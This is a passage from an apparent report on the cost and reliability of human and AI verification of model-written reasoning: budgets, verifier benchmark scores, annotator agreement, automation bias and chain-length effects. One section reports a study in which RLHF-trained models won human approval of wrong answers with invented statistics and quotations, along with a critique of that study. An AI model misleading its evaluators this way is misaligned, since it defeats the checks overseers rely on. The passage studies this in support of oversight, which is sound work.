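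Work can also stop without warning. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, follows a former content marketer who joined a Mercor project. Managers paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it. Stopping and restarting a project hurts the people involved and raises costs, because new checkers have to learn the instructions before they produce anything useful.

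### A budget for 1,000 solutions

The time a check will take can be estimated as follows:

hours = [chains × checkers per chain × (setup time + steps × time per step) + adjudication time] ÷ (1 − share discarded)

The cost is the hours multiplied by the wage. Setup time is the time a checker spends on the problem and the reference solution before judging any steps. Dividing by the share of usable items at the end accounts for those that fail. If 10% fail, an auditor who needs 1,000 good labels has to pay for about 1,111.

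The next table works this out for two sets of 1,000 solutions, with two independent checkers for each.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Setup time | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| Steps × time per step | 5 × 1 minute | 9.3 × 7.5 minutes |
| Time per reading | 6 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Two readings of 1,000 solutions | 200 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Adjudication | 5% of solutions, 10 minutes each: 8 hours | 18% of solutions, 90 minutes each: 270 hours |
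| Share discarded | 4% | 10% |
| Total time | 217 hours | 3,633 hours |
| Wage | $55 an hour | $85 an hour |
| Cost | $11,900 | $309,000 |
| Cost per solution | $12 | $309 |

The times per reading come from ReaLMistake and *Hard2Verify*, but the split between setup and steps is an assumption. The wages are the midpoints of the pay ranges in the generalist and geophysics advertisements. Yeadon and colleagues needed adjudication for 18% of their physics solutions, and Kamoi and colleagues discarded 3.8% of their cases. The other adjudication and discard figures are guesses, and an auditor should replace them with results from a pilot of perhaps 20 or 30 solutions.

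The hard set costs more mainly because it takes 17 times as many hours to check; the wage is only about one and a half times as high. Wages can be the larger factor in other fields. If the hard set consisted of legal arguments that took as long to check, and attorneys checked them at $400 an hour, the cost would be about $1.45 million.

One way to lower the hard figure is to replace the second reading and the adjudication with the kind of review used in *Hard2Verify*. Before discards, this takes 2,550 hours instead of 3,270 and saves about $61,000, but it makes the checkers less independent of each other. Another way is to give all the solutions to a problem to one person, who then does the setup only once. With 2.5 solutions per problem, as in *Hard2Verify*, this would save 12 minutes a reading, or about 400 hours and $34,000. However, a checker who misunderstands the problem would then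 misjudge all of its solutions.

The formula assumes that a step takes as long to check in a long chain as in a short one. That is a reasonable approximation for nine-step solutions, but an auditor should not apply it to chains of hundreds of steps without first timing how long some of those steps take to check.

### What an AI verifier finds for less than a dollar

In 2024, AI verifiers could do very little of this expensive checking, even for easy material. Kamoi and colleagues found that GPT-4 caught 60% of the faulty GPT-4 responses in the word-problem task, and only 12% and 13% in the other two tasks. Experts who judged a sample caught between 82% and 96%.

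Models have since become far better at this. *Hard2Verify* tested 29 on much harder material in 2025. Its main score, balanced F1, combines the share of right steps that a verifier accepts with the share of wrong steps that it flags. It is the harmonic mean of the two, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero. Six of the results were:

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | Balanced F1 |
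|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 |

The verifiers differ almost entirely in the share of wrong steps they flag. The weakest approve almost everything, so an auditor who looked only at how often they accept correct work would think them excellent. Even GPT-5 missed 21% of wrong steps. In a typical miss, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted a solution that proved an equation for a single input and then treated it as true for all inputs. The human annotators caught the error.

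GPT-5 did better on whole solutions, where flagging any step counts as rejecting the solution. The published percentages imply that it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions and six of the 42 sound ones. When asked for the first error, it named the right step in only 99 of the 158. Asking it to judge every step and taking the first one marked wrong raised its balanced F1 on this task from 69.7 to 75.7. A person checking a solution that GPT-5 has flagged can therefore expect to find an error, but it may not be in the step GPT-5 named.

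Scores for newer models are surprisingly similar. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 on steps in *Reasoning Jury*, half a point below GPT-5. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested later models on whole solutions and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5, compared with 89.7 for GPT-5 in the original study. The prompts were different, so the lower scores are not good evidence of a decline. Scores may have plateaued because some of the remaining disagreements are mistakes or debatable calls by the human annotators, in which case a better verifier would score only slightly higher.

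Running a verifier several times can help, depending on how the verdicts are combined. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran the small model GPT-5.4 mini eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps but also produced more false alarms. Majority voting is much less useful, and in *Reasoning Jury* it caught only 38% to 63% of wrong steps because the models seldom flagged exactly the same one.

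If an expert spends ten minutes on each wrongly flagged step, at $85 an hour, each false alarm would cost about $14, many times more than the AI check. In *Reasoning Jury*, a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.40 a solution and scored 73.7, while three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b that debated their verdicts cost $0.06 and scored 82.3. The human process in *Hard2Verify* would cost about $217 a solution at the same hourly rate.

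Human labels may also become less important for training verifiers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues produced 152,000 step labels without human annotators by having a model write each proof in both English and Lean, so that a computer could check the Lean version. A small model trained on these labels scored 72.8 for whole solutions on *Hard2Verify*, compared with 63.1 when trained on PRM800K. On Zheng and colleagues' easier test, the PRM800K version did better, scoring 83.0 to the other's 74.9. The automatic labels are noisy. Claude Opus 5 audited 30 steps labeled as errors in each of the two most common categories, and judged 13 of the 30 to be sound in each. No person checked those judgments, so the true share of bad labels could be higher or lower.

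## How often human checkers miss errors or disagree

One reading is seldom enough to catch every error, though a second can double the work of checking. In Kamoi and colleagues' study, experts missed up to 18% of the faulty responses, even though the material was short and easy. Suppose 300 of 1,000 solutions are flawed and a reader misses 18% of those. The reader then accepts 54 flawed solutions along with the 700 sound ones, so about 7% of the accepted solutions are wrong.

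### Measuring the quality of a check

An auditor most needs to know the miss rate, which is the share of real errors that a checker accepts as correct. Measuring it requires knowing where the errors are, so auditors usually put errors into sound chains, mix these chains in with the rest, and count how many of the planted errors the checkers catch.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate. If a checker misses 4 of 20, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. A checker who catches all 20 could still have a miss rate of up to about 15%. (With n planted errors and no misses, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n.)

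Planted errors should also resemble the ones that models make. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's work but had prepared them by hand, modeling the errors on those of language models. Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. An auditor who plants only arithmetic slips will therefore underestimate how often checkers miss errors.

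Model-written text may contain errors other than those planted to test a checker, which makes false alarms harder to count. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers to questions about source documents. Some answers repeated a planted false claim, but the judges also flagged some that had avoided it. Human reviewers checked 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that 22 were other real errors, two came from mislabeled answers and one was unclear. An auditor should therefore check what a person has flagged before counting it as a false alarm.

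When nobody knows where the errors are, the auditor can at least measure how often two checkers agree. The raw percentage is misleading if most of the work is sound, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they read carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

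Suppose two checkers each accept 90 of 100 solutions. They both accept 82, both reject 2 and disagree on 16, so they agree 84% of the time. Two people who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each had accepted 50 solutions and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. Comparing kappa between datasets is risky because it depends on the share of work each checker accepts. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also works for more than two checkers.

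Even a high kappa doesn't establish a low miss rate, since two checkers can overlook the same errors. At Beck and colleagues' catch rates, two people reading independently would both miss about 3% of the digit slips but 48% of the conceptual errors. A majority vote of three would catch only 23% of the conceptual errors, compared with 31% for one reader, because each reader is more likely to miss such an error than to catch it. Following up every flag that any of the three raised would catch 67%, but with more false alarms.

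### How often experts agree on the first error

Some of the most detailed figures on expert disagreement come from *PROCESSBENCH*, which contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve models to mathematics problems from four standard sets. The models used blank lines between steps inconsistently, so Zheng and colleagues had another model divide the solutions into steps again. This model altered the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

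The doctoral-level annotators had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. They marked the earliest wrong step or reported that there was none. Three of them read each solution. If they did not all give the same verdict, the researchers added a fourth reader and then a fifth, until three agreed. They discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, and the whole process eliminated about 30% of solutions. The table covers those they kept:

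| Problem set | Experts' verdict | Solutions kept | First three agreed | Needed a fourth reader | Needed a fifth reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | Flawed | 207 | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| | Sound | 193 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| MATH (competition) | Flawed | 594 | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| | Sound | 406 | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | Flawed | 661 | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
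| | Sound | 339 | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | Flawed | 759 | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| | Sound | 241 | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

Agreement fell steadily as the problems got harder. On flawed solutions to the hardest problems, the first three experts agreed less than half the time, even though they had reference solutions.

Agreement was much lower on flawed solutions than on sound ones, partly because the researchers counted experts as disagreeing if they placed the error at different steps. Three experts who marked steps 3, 4 and 4 would count as disagreeing even though all three rejected the solution. An auditor who only needs to know whether to accept a solution can expect better agreement than the table shows.

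In another respect, the table is too favorable, because Zheng and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, left out disputed solutions. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions. If they agreed on almost none of the discarded 30%, they agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions. The remaining solutions are probably also easier to judge, so a checker or an AI verifier will score higher on them than on unfiltered work.

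Discards also increase the work needed for each usable label. The kept solutions took an average of 3.5 readings each. If each discarded solution took five, the project needed about 5.6 readings for every solution it kept, nearly twice the initial three.

The researchers also dropped solutions with wrong final answers that the experts had judged sound. These made up less than 1% and came mostly from the two hardest sets. Unless the answer key was mistaken, at least three experts had missed the same error even though they could see the right answer. The researchers had no such check for solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

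Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-BEN*, handled disagreement through discussion. Their dataset has 3,595 solutions, averaging 13.7 steps, to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees marked the first error in each solution, classified it and gave a reason. If they disagreed, each saw the others' verdicts and reasons and could accept or rebut them. If they still disagreed, they read one another's rebuttals and decided whether to change their minds. The researchers kept a solution if at least two of the three then agreed. They discarded about 15% of solutions in total, including those that the annotators had called sound but whose final answer was wrong.

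All three annotators agreed on 72% to 92% of the retained solutions, depending on the subject. The average across subjects is about 81%, although the paper reports 76.4% overall. Counting the discarded solutions as disputed lowers the 81% to about 69%.

Sun and colleagues discarded half as large a share as Zheng and colleagues did, but this is not good evidence that their annotators were more reliable. Sun and colleagues required only two matching verdicts, and discussion gave the annotators a chance to agree. The main benefit of discussion is that a checker who has found a subtle error can explain it to the others, but a checker who was right can also give way to a more confident colleague. An auditor who uses discussion should record each checker's verdict beforehand, since only those verdicts show how reliable a single reading is.

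### Rushed readers and persuasive answers

Checkers miss more errors when they are short of time and the text is persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the original model to get high predicted ratings. This training might teach the model to give correct answers, or only answers that seem correct.

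The researchers tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only problems that the model got wrong both times:

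| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely made the models more accurate. Evaluators put in no less effort afterwards, using the full three minutes on questions both times and spending slightly longer on programs (558 seconds against 540). After RLHF, invented statistics and quotations made the model's wrong answers convincing to readers. Its programs were harder to read, and even faulty ones passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically wrote. Evaluators were also more often completely confident in wrong answers to the questions, so sending only doubtful cases to a second reader would have missed these.

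Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the explanation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a later attempt to replicate part of this work. They examined the code and found that the training process had cut the passages so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could not reward an argument for being true, only for sounding good. Training also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

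Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining reward while becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't read long references in full either. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper never mentions this choice.

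The critique seems right that the study provides little evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading, but this doesn't undermine the finding that people accepted more of the wrong outputs after training. The figures from before RLHF may be more useful to an auditor. Evaluators already accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers then, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, so reading one in three minutes would require a speed of 1,250 words a minute. If a time limit rules out reading the material, the check is close to worthless, however careful the checker is.

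### Seeing a verdict beforehand

People tend to stay close to the first judgment they see, an effect known as anchoring. This may affect reviewers who start from a colleague's verdict, as in the review rounds of *Hard2Verify*, or from an AI's. When the verdict comes from a machine, researchers also use the term "automation bias."

Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce accuracy, even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Checking a proof is different because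 a reader can test each inference, but these results show that expertise alone does not stop people from accepting wrong suggestions.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. They worked no faster but generally felt more confident. The language model also scored higher when the researchers graded it against the assisted labels. The task has no single right answer, so adopting a suggestion was not necessarily a mistake. But an auditor who lets an AI verifier influence the human labels and then tests the verifier against them will overestimate how good it is.

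In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected expert verdicts on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Annotators saw the problem, sometimes an official solution, and several AI assessments of the proof, including predictions of the first wrong step. Their instructions were not to trust these assessments by default and to base the label on their own mathematical judgment. They had to examine the whole proof, distinguish fatal errors from those a small correction would fix, and flag uncertain cases for discussion.

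Kong and colleagues did not test whether the instruction worked, so experts may have accepted some flawed proofs because an AI did. Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the invalid proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%. If the experts leaned towards the AI assessments, the true figures could be higher. Choosing proofs on which repeated AI checks gave inconsistent verdicts probably reduced this risk, because the experts may often have seen contradictory assessments and had to decide for themselves.

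Related experiments give little reason to rely on warnings. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers that AI-generated information could be inaccurate or incomplete did not substantially reduce trust, even among highly educated participants. Schroeder and colleagues told some annotators that the suggestions came from AI, but those annotators rated the suggestions about as helpful as the others did.

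Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, which about 70% consulted, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

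Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation looks more promising. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It also cites findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Difficult proofs will often not meet that condition. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

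The safest arrangement is for a checker to record a verdict before seeing the AI's assessment, then record any change afterward. Checkers can then still benefit from an AI verifier that spots errors people miss. The auditor can also measure anchoring on items with known errors, by counting how often checkers changed a correct verdict to a wrong one after seeing the AI's assessment and how often they changed a wrong verdict to a correct one.

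### Signs that a checking team is failing

A fall in the share of planted errors caught is the clearest warning that a checker is missing more errors, and it appears much sooner than a change in the acceptance rate. Suppose 30% of chains are flawed and tiredness raises a checker's miss rate from 10% to 40%. If there are no false alarms, the share of chains accepted rises only from 73% to 82%. An auditor would need about 200 chains from before the change and 200 from after to be reasonably sure that the rise was not chance. With planted errors, the auditor would need only about 20 from before and 20 from after. Lightman and colleagues mixed a similar number of pre-marked problems into each round of labeling for PRM800K.

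Acceptance rates are worth recording because they are easy to collect, but they are informative only if checkers receive the chains in random order. Chains checked late in a shift are then no better on average than those checked early, so a persistently higher acceptance rate late in the day suggests fatigue. If the easy chains come last, the same pattern is not evidence of fatigue.

The time a person took had almost no correlation with accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Participants spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, presumably because they had learned the task. Instead of tracking time, the researchers suggest watching for people who accept or reject every suggestion. They found that bonuses for the most accurate participants made no difference, and that people with a favorable view of AI missed more errors than skeptics did.

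A checker who has to explain only the steps they reject has a reason to accept doubtful ones, since accepting is less work. When Beck and colleagues required participants to supply a correction for each figure they rejected, participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Overall accuracy did not fall, but this result is worse for an auditor who cares more about missed errors than false alarms. Requiring a one-sentence justification for a random sample of accepted steps would bring the effort of accepting closer to that of rejecting.

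Rising agreement can also be a bad sign. If it starts just after checkers begin seeing AI verdicts, they may be copying those verdicts. The auditor can test this by hiding the verdicts for a random part of the work and comparing agreement and catch rates with the rest. A team that reports many arithmetic slips but hardly any missing conditions or misused theorems may also have stopped following the argument, since checkers can spot a wrong sum without following it.

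When a checker is removed for failing a test with planted errors, someone else has to reread a sample of the work that checker accepted since last passing a test. If the sample contains errors, they have to reread everything accepted in that period. Testing more often leaves less work to reread.

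## How effort grows with the length of the reasoning

The budget formula above used the same time per step and the same number of checkers for chains of any length. But late steps in a long chain can depend on results from many pages back, and a longer chain has more steps where every checker could miss an error. Two simple models show how much work each effect could add, though there is little data to test them against.

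### Looking back

The time for one reading can be divided into judging steps and looking back at earlier ones:

time = a·n + r·(total look-backs)

Here n is the number of steps, a is the time to judge a step once everything it relies on is at hand, and r is the time to find and reread one earlier result. If a is 2 minutes, r is half a minute, and every step requires rereading two earlier results, each step takes 3 minutes however long the chain is. Ten steps then take 30 minutes, and 100 steps take 300.

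The number of look-backs per step may also grow, because later steps have more to draw on. Suppose step i needs i/5 look-backs, so that step 10 needs two and step 100 needs 20. A chain of n steps then needs n(n + 1)/10 look-backs in total and takes 2n + 0.05·n(n + 1) minutes to verify.

| Steps | Two look-backs per step | Step i needs i/5 look-backs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 25.5 minutes |
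| 100 | 300 minutes (5 hours) | 705 minutes (about 12 hours) |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 868 hours |

If the time spent looking back grows with each step, a reader spends more time looking back than judging once a chain exceeds about 40 steps. Later steps also take longer to check. In a 100-step chain, the second half takes 68% of the time, so a reader who stops at a fatal error at step 50 saves about two-thirds of the work.

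The growing case probably overestimates the effort of checking a tidy proof, where the author collects results into a few lemmas and later steps cite only those. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning to verify reasoning, describes the opposite extreme, in which a verifier judges each step together with the problem and all the steps before it. A person who did this by rereading from the start each time would read 5,050 steps to check a chain of 100.

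Even if every step needs only two look-backs, r can grow when the reader has to search for the earlier result. Asking the model to number its steps and cite the earlier ones each step uses should keep r roughly constant. The reader still has to check the citations, since a step may rely on something it doesn't cite.

### More steps need more checkers

A longer chain usually contains more errors, so it takes more checkers to reduce the number left over to the same level. Suppose each step is wrong with probability p, each checker misses any given error with probability m, and the checkers' misses are independent. Someone corrects every error that any of them finds. The chain starts with n·p errors on average. One checker leaves n·p·m of them, two leave n·p·m², and k checkers leave n·p·mᵏ. Keeping this number at or below a target ε requires:

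k ≥ ln(np/ε) / ln(1/m)

The table uses p = 0.02, m = 0.3 and a target of ε = 0.01, which means at most about one chain in 100 still contains an error after checking. The last two columns show the number of checkers multiplied by the reading times above.

| Steps | Errors at the start | Checkers needed | Total time, two look-backs per step | Total time, growing look-backs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
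| 100 | 2 | 5 | 25 hours | 59 hours |
| 1,000 | 20 | 7 | 350 hours | 6,070 hours |

Making a chain ten times longer adds about two checkers, a small increase compared with the extra reading. At $60 an hour, checking the 1,000-step chain would cost $21,000 with two look-backs per step and about $364,000 if the number of look-backs per step grows.

The formula is also almost exact for an auditor who rejects flawed chains instead of repairing them and wants to know how many errors remain in those that pass. But few long chains would pass. At an error rate of 2% per step, only 13% of 100-step chains are free of errors, and almost no 1,000-step chains are. An auditor who needs sound chains of that length has to repair them or use a model that errs less often. If the error rate per step falls in inverse proportion to the length, n·p stays the same and three checkers are still enough.

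The number of checkers needed also depends on the target. Someone collecting training labels may care about the share of wrong labels rather than whether any one chain is perfect, in which case the number doesn't depend on the chain's length.

### Errors that every checker misses

Independence is the least realistic assumption in this model. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and AI models on chains with planted flaws, and omissions were the hardest for both to detect. According to the paper, this is because a reader can point to a contradiction or an invented fact, but has to notice what is absent to catch an omission. An AI verifier added to a human team may therefore miss many of the same omissions.

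Suppose 5% of errors are invisible to every checker, while each checker's overall miss rate is still 30%. A 1,000-step chain starts with 20 errors, so on average one survives however many people check it. Under the independent model, seven checkers would leave an average of 0.004 errors. To reach the target of 0.01, the invisible share would have to be below one error in 2,000 for this chain, but only below one in 20 for a 10-step chain. Shared blind spots therefore matter much more in long chains.

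Checkers can also miss the same errors because some errors are harder to spot than others. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people missed 18% of digit slips and 69% of conceptual errors. If a chain contained equal numbers of both, the average miss rate would be 43.5%, and the independent model would predict that seven checkers would together miss 0.3% of errors. They would actually miss 3.7%, nearly all of them conceptual. An auditor who worries mainly about conceptual errors should use the 69% miss rate in the formula. If all 20 errors in the 1,000-step chain were conceptual, meeting the target would take 21 checkers.

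It may be better to give checkers different jobs than to hire 21 people to do the same one. For example, one checker could list the conditions an argument needs before reading it. A checker who had noted that a divisor must be nonzero would look for that condition when the chain divided x² = 3x by x.

### How long chains are now

Current models write chains long enough for these differences to matter. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine model configurations on 113 problems from mathematics and physics, most of them unsolved. The next table shows the average output per problem for five of the configurations. The reading times assume 0.75 words per token and 200 words a minute.

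| Model | Average output tokens | Approximate words | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22,200 | 16,700 | 1.4 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 37,100 | 27,800 | 2.3 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 48,400 | 36,300 | 3.0 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61,800 | 46,400 | 3.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80,300 | 60,200 | 5.0 hours |

These times cover only reading, and checking would take far longer. Formulas also take longer to read than prose. At 85 tokens a step, the average in the AIME chains from *Reasoning Jury*, the DeepSeek output would have about 727 steps. Checking it once would take 36 hours in the model with two look-backs per step and 465 hours in the one with growing look-backs. The true figure could lie outside this range, because two minutes may be far too long for a 60-word step or far too short for a hard one.

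The reading time is hypothetical for closed models. Wang and colleagues note that developers of these models hide the reasoning, so an outside auditor can't read most of the text behind these token counts.

A program checks the answers on this test, so nobody has to read the chains to score it. For instance, the program compares a proposed formula with a known numerical value, or confirms that a constructed object has the required properties. Agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence that a formula is right, though it isn't a proof. An auditor who can put a question in this form, or get a formal proof of the answer, avoids most of the reading.

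Chains on other material can be much shorter. In *TRACE* (2026), a different paper from *TRACES* above, average chain length ranged from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B, or two to 20 minutes of reading. Sentence count is a poor guide to length. In the same experiment, DeepSeek-R1's chains averaged 197 sentences and QwQ-32B's averaged 40, but DeepSeek-R1's were a quarter shorter in tokens.

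The length has to be estimated for GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model. At its maximum setting, it took 19.2 minutes per task on the test suite of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It writes 71 tokens a second, according to *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, the Korean edition of the firm's page on the model. If it wrote continuously, it would have produced about 82,000 tokens per task, which would take five hours to read. The real number is probably lower, because the model uses software tools in many of the tasks and may spend part of the time waiting for them.

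Running a task cost $6.24 on average. At $60 an hour, five hours of reading would cost about $300, almost 50 times as much. Even if the length estimate is several times too high, reading everything the model writes would cost much more than generating it.

### What long chains contain

The length of a chain overstates the amount of argument in it, because models repeat themselves and try approaches that fail. DeltaBench, a dataset that He and colleagues published in 2025, is the most detailed human record of this. It has 1,236 chains on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning problems. The chains average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, and the longest has 13,246 tokens. They came from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which were among the first models trained to reason at length.

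The researchers labeled sections rather than individual steps. The chains have so many steps that judging each one would have been very hard for annotators, and many steps were too small or contributed too little to be worth judging. A program first split each chain into steps at blank lines. GPT-4 then grouped the steps into sections, each covering one sub-task, and wrote a short summary of each section. Sections of more than 50 steps went through the process again.

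Annotators recorded whether each section tried a new strategy, whether it helped reach the right answer, whether it contained an error, and whether it included reflection on earlier work. They also explained and corrected any error. To make these judgments, a reader must know how the section fits into the chain.

On average, 27% of the sections were redundant, meaning they did not help reach the right answer, and 67.8% of the reflections were useless by the same standard. Both figures may be too high for chains in general. Before any human work, the researchers used automatic checks to select chains likely to contain errors, and a reflection can hardly help reach the right answer in a chain that never gets there. The models are also nearly two years old.

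Annotation cost about $15 per "data unit", according to the appendix, which presumably means a chain. If so, the whole dataset cost about $18,500. The 74 annotators had master's or doctoral degrees. Each item had three annotators and two reviewers, and five more people made spot checks.

The price of $15 per chain is surprisingly low. Reading an average chain once at 200 words a minute takes about 17 minutes. If the three annotators each read it in full and shared the whole $15, they earned no more than $18 an hour, even if judging took no time at all. Either the pay was low for people with these qualifications, or not everyone read the whole chain. $15 is unlikely to buy careful expert checking of a long chain. Checking the nine-step solutions in *Hard2Verify* cost ten times as much, at $60 an hour.

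### Repetition and changes of plan

Repetition should reduce the effort needed per step in a long chain, because a reader who recognizes a calculation from earlier can approve it quickly. Backtracking increases the effort, because when the model abandons an approach, the reader has to work out which earlier results still hold without its assumptions.

The two effects can easily cancel out. In the 100-step chain that needs 300 minutes with two look-backs per step, the reader would save 67.5 minutes if 27 of the steps were repeats that took half a minute each instead of three. Ten changes of plan by the model would add 70 minutes if the reader needed seven minutes after each one to work out what still holds.

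Skipping redundant text probably saves less effort than DeltaBench's 27% figure suggests, because the figure includes dead ends as well as repeats. A dead end is new text, and the reader can skip it only after learning that nothing later relies on it. Summarizing the chain first would remove many of these passages, but it might also repair the errors in them.

Backtracking is common in current long chains. Wang and colleagues used keywords to count how often three openly available models switched strategy, and found 1.4 to 1.8 switches per 1,000 tokens, or about 85 in an average chain from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 108 in one from Kimi K2.6. If a reader spent seven minutes sorting out each switch, 85 switches would add about ten hours to a single reading. No more than 1% of each model's responses contained loops of literal repetition, although the models may have repeated work in different words.

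Switching became more frequent as problems got harder. GLM 5.1 switched 1.0 times per 1,000 tokens on problems with known solutions and 3.0 times on problems whose solution would be a major breakthrough. A reader would therefore need more time per page on the hardest problems.

The longest chains are also the most likely to be wrong. In every model with a reported comparison, failed attempts were longer on average than successful ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol Max, the averages were 39,900 and 18,400 tokens. This is partly because most failures were on unsolved problems. But even among the ten problems with known solutions, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures were about three times as long as its successes (79,100 tokens against 24,700). An auditor who reads everything will spend most of their time on chains that fail.

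Checkers may also miss more errors as chains get longer. In DeltaBench, AI models that read a whole chain and listed its faulty sections did markedly worse at 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than at 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models, which scored the sections one after another, varied less with length but did worse overall. These were early models, and the longer chains may have come from harder problems. If human checkers have the same difficulty, the reliability model underestimates how many checkers are needed. With a miss rate of 0.5 instead of 0.3, a 1,000-step chain would need 11 checkers instead of 7.

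### Difficulty and length

Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *ProJudge* that harder problems generally led to more steps, but their data support this only weakly. A reliable link would make budgeting easier, because an auditor could charge by the step. Their test set contains 2,400 solutions to school and competition problems, averaging 20.8 steps each. AI models that can also interpret images wrote most of the solutions, and the rest are reference solutions. Six experts judged the steps in the model-written solutions, using a reference solution for each problem. The set has 50,118 step labels in total.

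| Subject | Average steps, school problems | Average steps, competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| Physics | 21.5 | 26.0 |
| Chemistry | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Biology | 15.2 | 18.0 |

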